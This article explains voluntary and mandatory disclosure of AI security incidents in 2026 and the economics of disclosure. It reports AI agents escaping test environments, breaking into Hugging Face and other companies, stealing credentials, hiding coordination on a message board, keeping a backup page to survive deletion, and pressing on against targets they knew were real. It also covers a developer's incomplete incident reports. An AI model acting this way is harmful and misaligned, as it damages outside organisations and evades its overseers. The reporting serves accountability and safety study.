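# Voluntary public disclosure of AI security incidents: when it helps a company and when it gives competitors material

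## What is a voluntary disclosure, and what must be reported anyway?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own towards a goal. Agents write and run code, log in to services and look for weaknesses in software, and in 2026 some broke into computer systems without the owners' permission. After such an incident, the companies involved have to decide whom to tell and how much, though the law settles part of this. A voluntary disclosure is anything a company publishes about the incident beyond what a law or contract requires it to publish.

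The term "AI security incident" covers unauthorised access or damage in which an AI system was the attacker, the target or the route in. Statutes use narrower definitions, based on deaths and injuries, personal data or the interests of investors, so a security engineer can consider an intrusion very serious even when it meets none of them.

### Victim, developer, supplier

A company can have one of three roles in an incident. The victim owns the systems or data that the agent reached. The developer built the model that drove the agent. The supplier made the product, such as a code library or cloud service, through which the agent got in. The victim has server logs, the developer may have a record of the agent's actions and written reasoning, and the supplier knows the flaw and which other customers run the same product. A complete account usually needs evidence from more than one of them.

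A company can be both the developer of the AI involved in an incident and a victim of it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their evaluation environment, the closed computer system in which a developer tests a model's abilities, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was also a victim. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the models also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. In other incidents, an outsider runs the agent on a commercial model, and the developer may hear of the break-in late or not at all.

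### Five levels of openness

The most private form of disclosure is a notice sent only to those affected, such as a message asking customers to replace their passwords. A report to an authority goes further because it gives the facts to someone with the power to investigate, though usually in confidence. In a short public notice, the company tells everyone that an incident happened, roughly when, and whether anyone needs to act.

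A technical account, or post-mortem, is a published report of the incident's timeline, causes, effects and repairs. It may include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as addresses or file names, that others can use to check whether the same attacker reached them. A company is most open when it releases logs or transcripts, the raw record of what the agent did, so that outsiders can draw their own conclusions without relying on the company's interpretation.

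Companies often move up these levels over weeks, publishing a short first notice and adding detail as the investigation proceeds. This is called staged disclosure. A higher level does not always include everything in the lower ones, since a confidential report to a regulator can contain facts that a long public account leaves out.

AI developers had published some reports about attacks before 2026. A 2025 overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares the safety practices of AI companies, lists OpenAI reports on malicious use of its models going back to February 2024, a Google report from January 2025 and an Anthropic one from March 2025. Those reports describe other people's wrongdoing and the company's success in stopping it. It is much less comfortable for a company to report that its own agent escaped its control or that its own defences failed.

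### The legal minimum in December 2026

Five sets of rules matter most, and they bind different parties. The AI statutes of California, New York and the European Union bind the developer. European data-protection law mainly binds the victim. US securities rules apply to any company involved that has shares listed in the United States.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the report become public? |
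|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Closely similar definition | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New state office for AI oversight | No |
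| EU AI Act, Article 55, with code of practice | "Serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours to the authority; "without undue delay" to people at high risk | National data-protection authority; people affected | Not as a rule |
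| US securities rules, Form 8-K | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company judges it material | Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes |

#### California

SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

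1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
2. harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about, which means a single event with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
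4. a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

An ordinary break-in, even a large one, meets none of the conditions that depend on harm. Code theft and weeks of repair work seldom add up to $1 billion, and the statute does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage. Only the deception clause can apply when nobody is hurt and little is destroyed, and it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out. It is debatable whether that exclusion covers an agent that escapes from a test of its hacking skills.

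California did not treat the Hugging Face intrusion as reportable because it judged that the incident fell short of the SB 53 threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Pho also reported that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, complained that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted the senator's earlier, broader bill. OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

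The state would have learned little from a report under SB 53 anyway. The form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from internal use of the model. Developers and members of the public file through a confidential portal, described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The legislature's stated reason for the exemption is that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that California still has to make sure that enough information about serious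 incidents reaches the government.

The statute also limits what a developer may say in a voluntary disclosure. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them.

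A state can still investigate or sue a company over an event below the reporting threshold. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported the state's claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products are.

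#### New York and other jurisdictions

New York's RAISE Act follows most of California's law but gives developers less time to report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no one has to report an incident under it yet. The state opened its online portal on 10 November, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes, and large developers have until the new year to register.

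In the statutory text that the New York State Senate publishes, the 72 hours start either with a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred or when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by postponing the formal finding. But the definition of a critical safety incident depends largely on death, injury and catastrophic damage, so the shorter deadline does little to get intrusions like those seen in 2026 reported.

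New York's reports also stay out of public view. They are exempt from the state's public-records law, even after the office passes them to another government body, according to the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. However, the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* gives the office rulemaking power under which it may consider further reporting or publication requirements, and the section expressly mentions information from after a critical safety incident. Such a rule could make some disclosures that are now voluntary mandatory.

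Ziosi notes that Illinois has adopted a similar framework. China has had reporting duties for longer. The Future of Life Institute cites 2023 rules that require generative AI providers who detect illegal content or misuse to stop it promptly and inform the authorities. Those rules cover content and misuse more than break-ins, which China addresses in separate cybersecurity law.

#### The EU AI Act and models that nobody outside has used

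Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. An incident is serious under the Act if it leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

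A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories send a first report within two days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They send a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined to sign but is still bound by the Act. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face intrusion.

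For models on the European market, the bar for mandatory reporting is much lower than California's, since a serious cyberattack is enough even if nobody is hurt. But Constantin reported that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work at Hugging Face.

The text of the Act strongly supports that doubt. A "provider" is someone who develops a model and places it on the market or puts a system into service. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. A recital adds that the obligations should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

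The Act might still cover an incident involving an internal model. Article 2's exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that has reached another company's servers is acting in the real world, although the phrase was meant for planned trials, not escapes. The recital's condition about people's rights might not be met if an agent reached personal data. The Commission's guidelines treat all development after the start of a large training run as part of one model's life cycle, so an internal version built on the same base as a released product might count as that product.

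An unreleased model probably falls outside Article 55 if no related model has been released, but it is unclear whether the article covers one that shares a base with a product on sale. If a released model played any part in an intrusion, its provider would have to consider filing a report for that reason alone.

California's law has no such gap, because a model counts as a frontier model once its training passes the compute threshold, whether or not it is released. Large developers must also send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Even so, a developer may not have to report an intrusion by an unreleased model under either law, in California because the intrusion did too little harm and in Europe because the model was never on the market.

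#### Personal data, and a case in Spain

The reporting duties in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are the same whoever or whatever the attacker was. Article 33 requires the organisation that controls the data to notify the national authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely. The notification must describe the kind of breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the countermeasures, though the organisation may supply these details in phases. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. A supplier that processes the data on the organisation's behalf must alert the organisation. The developer of the attacking model has no duty under these rules unless the breach involves personal data for which it is responsible.

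In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches. The 72-hour rule applies until an amendment takes effect.

For example, on 14 September 2026 Spain's data-protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach in which the attacker had reportedly used an AI agent. The AEPD's post, *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, describes the attack in two sentences. The agent searched generic files for vulnerabilities and logged in. It then looked for flaws in the application on its own, found one, and could then alter personal data and open invoices.

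The agency was relying on the victim's own notification, which it had not yet analysed. It warned that the use of a particular model does not mean that anyone compromised the model or its provider's systems, and that a single notification does not establish a statistical trend. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* that the agency named neither the organisation nor the model. The agency did draw practical lessons, including that risk analyses should explicitly cover AI-supported attacks and that response procedures built for manual attacks may be too slow.

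The victim in Spain filed a compulsory report and stayed anonymous, and the authority decided what to tell the public. The model's developer, if it knew of the case, had no part in the announcement. Confidential reporting can therefore lead to a public warning, but only with as much detail as the authority chooses to release.

#### Listed companies

Of the five sets of rules, only the US securities rules make the standard report public. Since December 2023, a listed company has had to file a Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision, but the US Attorney General can postpone the filing for national security or public safety reasons.

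The filing covers the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. The rules expressly let the company omit technical detail about its systems or its response that would hinder repairs. They define an incident by the danger to the company's own information systems, so the cybersecurity item would not clearly apply to a listed developer whose agent damaged only somebody else's servers. Other rules might still require that developer to warn investors about lawsuits or lost revenue. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had listed shares in July 2026.

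### What is left to the company

None of these rules requires a company to publish a technical account, indicators of compromise, logs or transcripts. They require a short public notice only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when a listed company has a material incident. Under the GDPR, an organisation must also make a public announcement instead of contacting each person at high risk if contacting them all would take disproportionate effort.

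OpenAI's report of 26 August 2026 illustrates how much a company can disclose beyond what the law requires. Constantin's summary of it includes warning signs that staff saw in May and June, the number of servers the agents reached, and a finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. If SB 53 had required a report, a date and a few plain sentences, filed confidentially, could have been enough.

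A developer whose agent has broken into another company's systems without hurting anyone can therefore usually choose whether to tell the public. If it does, it also chooses when to publish, whether to name the model, whether to explain the cause or only the effects, and whether to provide evidence that others can check. The victim has the same choices once it has notified the data-protection authority and the people at risk, and so does the supplier once it has met its duties to customers. Some contracts limit these choices by requiring prompt notice to a customer, and others by forbidding a company to publish what it learned from a partner.

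## What did AI companies disclose in 2026, and when?

Between July and September 2026, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google publicly disclosed break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI's agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in a software service and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real companies while taking similar tests in an environment that should have had no internet connection but did.

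### Hugging Face reports an unknown attacker

The first public notice was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July. An autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure earlier that week and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and promised to contact any affected customers directly.

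Hugging Face's notice was unusually detailed for one published within days. It listed the company's repairs, advised users to replace their access tokens and outlined how the intruder had got in. Hugging Face also said it had used its own AI tools to work through a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. Commercial AI providers had blocked that analysis at first because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff had to run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face had also informed the police and hired outside forensic specialists, whom it did not name.

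### OpenAI names its own models

According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face about them. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in, and its evidence included the address of an OpenAI server.

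The next day, 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and "an even more capable pre-release model", both running with reduced safeguards for an internal test. It called its findings preliminary and did not name the software through which the agents had got out. OpenAI presented the two companies as partners in its headline and included a friendly statement by Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. His praise for the cooperation also appeared in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

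OpenAI wrote in the notice that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the notice did not mention that staff had seen related activity weeks earlier.

Other AI executives soon demanded more detail. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report after its review but had given no date. It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions the day before.

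Hugging Face published its technical account first, on 27 July (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026). The document is 23 pages long (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI contributed to it. In a passage reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it had reconstructed about 17,600 actions that took place between 9 and 13 July. It recovered them from logs on a server that the agents had used and matched them with its own records. According to noze, 7,677 of the actions took place on Saturday 11 July.

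OpenAI added seven points to its notice on 28 July. It described the stronger model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. A week earlier it had called the model "pre-release", which suggested that it did plan to release it. OpenAI also identified the flawed software as Artifactory, which stores and distributes software packages. Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had by then confirmed this. OpenAI also mentioned other victims for the first time. The agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and "a few accounts" in other tests. OpenAI said it had so far found nothing else of similar severity or scale.

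A further update on 29 July named the outside reviewers. The security company CrowdStrike was checking OpenAI's understanding of the intrusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, were to study the models' behaviour and publish their own findings.

### Anthropic goes back through its old tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records for tests in which a model had got online by mistake. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Four of the six had hit the same organisation, so the six runs amounted to three incidents with three main victims.

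Anthropic reported that it began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, after finding the first suspicious transcripts. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment the models had been using. It reached two of the organisations before publication, and neither had noticed the break-in.

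The post included details that Anthropic could easily have left out. In the most serious case, a model called Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It had recognised that the target was real and carried on. In another, the model Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. It then used credentials stolen from one of those systems, which belonged to a security company. An unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

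Anthropic explained that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines online, but wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It withheld the names of the three organisations and nearly all the transcripts, but promised to publish a lightly redacted version of one within a week. It planned for METR to review the incidents with access to all the transcripts, but had not yet settled the arrangement. Anthropic also used part of the post to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's.

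### Meta's statement

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August in a statement to news organisations. It blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access during a test, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", as quoted in *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Claims Journal.

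Meta named neither the model nor the victim. The Information, a technology news site, learned from its own sources that the model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had promoted as its best for programming, and that it had altered the victim's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters that the incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had described. It also said that no model had escaped from a sealed environment and that there were "no current open issues".

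### OpenAI's technical report

At the Black Hat security conference in early August, OpenAI revealed that its agents had used Artifactory as a message board to leave notes for each other, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The notice of 21 July and its updates had not mentioned this.

The full technical report followed on 26 August. It runs to 38 pages and ends with a dated table of events from 20 April to 20 July. OpenAI published a shorter post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which includes fragments of the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside review by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor, also appeared that day.

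The report corrected several dates or made them more precise. The early-August version, which Willison (2026) summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, put OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July. The report changed the date to 17 July.

Its most damaging new facts concerned the weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent use the message board and also saw agents get online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents taking a security test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had caused an Artifactory outage, investigators found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They shut that installation down, rebuilt it and told JFrog about the flaw the next day. Security tests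 resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way online. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter post it wrote that they "should have".

OpenAI also reported that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. It examined why the agents had gone so far and reported that, before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's later check found that a monitoring system it already ran elsewhere would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not applied it to these tests.

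In its report, OpenAI identified the most active model only as an "internal-only research model" and the owner of the service where agents stored stolen material only as "Organization 1". It did name Modal, a cloud company, because agents had taken over a customer's application there, and it quoted Modal's assurance that its own platform was unharmed. OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, so METR and Redwood Research were the only reviewers it had promised would publish independently.

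### Outsiders find more

The technical report covered the attack on Hugging Face and the events leading up to it. In September, outside researchers began to find activity by OpenAI's agents that the company had not disclosed.

On Friday 4 September, the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, described about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had been almost unused for a decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had confirmed the episode only after a Reuters story, and that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks. OpenAI had written in its shorter 26 August post that agents sometimes left notes for each other on outside systems, but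 it gave an invented example and did not mention the wiki.

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI explained its handling of the two events by classifying them differently. It treated the Hugging Face attack as a traditional security incident because the attack had affected the security of OpenAI and others. It treated the wiki case as misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. The distinction has some merit, since a wiki invites strangers to write on it, but the site's administrator had to delete the agents' pages, and one agent made a backup page to survive the deletions.

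More cases followed within days. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) described agents' messages on a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher and on simple text-sharing sites. The same day, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) told OpenAI's chief executive in a letter that the agents' campaign was wider than the company had disclosed, and cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. Researchers separately linked OpenAI's agents to malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective found the activity.

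### Did the report leave out activity in May?

On 16 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the July attack. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) carried the story that day, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) gave a fuller version. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, had found evidence that the agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and, from 13 May, used them to send unusually formatted files to the company's servers. He and others who examined the evidence thought the activity went beyond what OpenAI had described in August. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had disclosed the 13 May event.

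OpenAI's report does contain an entry for that date. During a training run that had permission to go online, an agent needed a missing file and suspected it came from Hugging Face. It searched for the file using a Hugging Face user's credential that was already exposed on the internet. Thirteen days later, according to the report, agents found six such credentials, used them to create a storage area on Hugging Face and set up an application there that relayed their web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the events of 26 May with the July attack.

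So OpenAI had disclosed that its agents misused Hugging Face accounts in May. However, its description of 13 May is much narrower than Wiedermann-Moeller's. It mentions one credential and a search for one file, but not a second account or odd files sent to the servers. The table of key events at the end of OpenAI's report omits 13 May and describes an upload to Hugging Face on 26 May as the "earliest confirmed file written to an external platform". If Wiedermann-Moeller is right, agents were sending files to an outside company almost two weeks earlier, though OpenAI may have been counting only files stored in a repository.

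Two outside experts, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, supported his attribution. Hegel found that the activity closely matched the agents' known behaviour. The researchers stressed that they had no evidence of a successful break-in in May, and neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the events in July. OpenAI privately told Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller had flagged. The criticism that the August account was incomplete therefore looks sound, but the evidence does not show that OpenAI left the activity out on purpose.

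By 17 September, OpenAI had published six more incidents, the first under its new disclosure rules (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) described the rules as a framework for disclosing misalignment, so they covered the kind of event that OpenAI had previously kept separate from security incidents.

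### Google, and Irregular's account

Google was the last to disclose, confirming a Bloomberg report of 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three company systems during security tests in May. Irregular then stated that the breaches disclosed by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were part of the same issue, and that it had told the developers concerned in late July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that this changed the meaning of the incidents. The models' abilities would be the main concern if four laboratories had independently lost control of their models, but if one firm set up a test environment badly, the problem is largely how the laboratories supervise their suppliers.

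Irregular's account fits what the developers said. Anthropic and Meta had both described test machines at Irregular that were online by mistake, and OpenAI gave the same explanation for its own incidents there. That explanation does not cover the separate attack on Hugging Face, which started in OpenAI's own environment and depended on flaws that its agents discovered. It also does not explain why Anthropic's models behaved differently once they had evidence that their targets were real. Constantin placed the incidents in May, while Anthropic dates its earliest to April, so the problem had probably lasted for some weeks.

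Irregular also had a commercial interest in presenting the breaches as one mistake, since a single configuration error looks better than a series of failures. Its statement means that Google had known for about seven weeks when Bloomberg's story appeared. By its own account, Irregular knew of all four affected developers when it told Reuters in August that there were no open issues. The environment may well have been repaired by then, but the public had heard of only three of the developers.

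### More than a hundred notices

Researchers were still finding cases in September. On the 24th, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico. The researchers also suspected an attack on a cryptocurrency exchange that month, which would mean that agents were still escaping after all the repairs OpenAI had announced.

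OpenAI then gave a much larger figure for affected third parties. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Reuters reported the number on 1 October, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI had reported four accounts on four services and a few others. The two figures measure different things, since misaligned activity can be much milder than taking over an account. But anyone relying on the July update would have badly underestimated how many organisations the agents had affected.

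### Who published without being asked?

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own initiative, before anyone outside the company had reported it. Anthropic did the same with its incidents, under less pressure, because the victims it contacted hadn't noticed them and no reporter had the story. After it notified those victims and Irregular on 27 July, however, it could no longer count on the incidents staying secret.

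OpenAI's announcement of 21 July also came before any public accusation. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and held evidence that pointed to an OpenAI server, so OpenAI probably could not have kept its part secret for long. OpenAI confirmed the wiki story only after the press reported it. It published the six incidents in mid-September itself, under rules it had promised after the wiki story.

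Meta and Google disclosed their incidents through the press. Meta issued its statement within about a day of The Information's report, which relied on inside sources. Neither company is known to have published a technical account at the time.

The table sets the five disclosures side by side. For OpenAI, it covers only the attack on Hugging Face, except where it says otherwise.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
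|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | 9 July, earliest recovered action | Late May, when staff saw agents online; alerts on 27 June and 5 July | April, in transcripts that nobody had checked for this | May | May |
| Recognition | Week of 13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 23–24 July | Late July, through Irregular | Late July, through Irregular |
| Notice to those affected | Public advice on 16 July; direct contact promised | Hugging Face on 20 July; more than 100 organisations by 26 September, for all incidents | 27 July; one of three not reached by 30 July | Not known | Not known |
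| Publication | Notice on 16 July; technical account on 27 July | Notice on 21 July; technical report on 26 August | 30 July | 5 August, press statement | 18 September, confirmation of a press report |
| Who was named | No attacker at first | GPT-5.6 Sol, Hugging Face, JFrog, Modal | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Irregular | Irregular | Gemini |
| What was withheld | Names of the forensic specialists | Name of the research model; "Organization 1" | Victims; research model's name; most transcripts | Model and victim | Most details beyond the month and the number of systems |
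| Outside reviewers | Forensic specialists | CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research | METR, planned | None known | None known |
| Recognition to publication | A few days | 2 days | 7 days | 1 to 2 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| First sign to publication | 7 days | 8 weeks | 3 to 4 months | 2 to 3 months | About 4 months |

### Time to notice and time to publish

OpenAI went public two days after the alert of 19 July and one day after it connected its agents with Hugging Face, which is very fast for a company reporting its own fault. Those two days show how quickly it decided to publish once its leaders understood what had happened. But about eight weeks had passed since the first sightings in late May, mostly because of poor monitoring and warnings that did not reach the right people.

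At Anthropic, too, most of the delay came before anyone recognised the problem. The evidence had been in its transcripts since April, and the company took only a week to publish once it searched them. A developer that never searches its old records can therefore appear to have no disclosure delays, because it finds no incidents to disclose.

Google, by contrast, had known since late July, so late detection does not explain most of the seven weeks before it published. It may have needed some of that time to investigate and to contact the three companies. Anthropic had the same supplier and the same number of incidents, and it published three days after notifying its victims, while it was still trying to reach one of them.

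## Why would a company disclose when silence is allowed?

No rule required Anthropic or Google to tell the public about their incidents, but both eventually did. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers of goods and managers of listed companies, and their models include reasons both to disclose and to stay silent.

### Silence as bad news

The oldest of these models implies that a seller gains nothing by staying silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they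 can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best to print the true number.

A seller can always state the exact quality of its product and get the price for that quality, so it will make a vague statement only if doing so earns at least as much. But buyers will pay no more than the average value of the products described that way, which is less than the value of the best one unless all are equal. The sellers with the best products therefore state their exact quality, then the next best do the same, until buyers know the quality of every product, a process economists call unravelling.

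*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman, expecting this, reports everything.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and a sensible buyer assumes that anything left out is no better than the worst item reported. This version fits a short incident notice better than the full-disclosure result does. OpenAI's notice of 21 July, for example, mentioned its own security team's discovery but not the earlier sightings. Whoever wrote the notice may not have known about them, a possibility neither paper deals with.

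Before July 2026, hardly anyone inferred from a developer's silence that its models had been breaking into other companies during tests. If unravelling worked for AI incidents, customers would assume that a developer that published nothing had suffered the worst possible incident, and every developer with a lesser one would quickly disclose it. The law would then only have to forbid false statements. Grossman was asking what compulsory disclosure adds to such a ban.

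The argument that companies will disclose because buyers treat silence as bad news depends on conditions that incidents rarely meet. Disclosure must cost the seller nothing, and buyers must be able to check what the seller tells them. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information and draw the right conclusion when it is withheld. Even an honest account can be hard to check. A victim can compare a date or a number of servers with its own logs, but almost nobody can test a developer's assurance that it found no further activity.

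People may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. Big Think reported on a study in *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in which people got lower returns in an information-sharing game when they treated no news as good news. If customers make the same mistake, silence hurts a company less than it would hurt Grossman's seller.

### What disclosure costs

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. His model includes a proprietary cost, the loss a company suffers because rivals, litigants or others can use what it publishes. Even a small cost is enough to stop the unravelling.

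Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from zero to 100, and labelling it costs the seller the value of six apples. A seller with 50 apples still labels the box. A seller with ten would keep only four after paying for the label, and does better without it. The dividing line is at 12, because a labelled box of 12 leaves the seller with six, and an unlabelled box also sells for six, the average of all the boxes below the line. If the cost doubles, the line moves up to 24.

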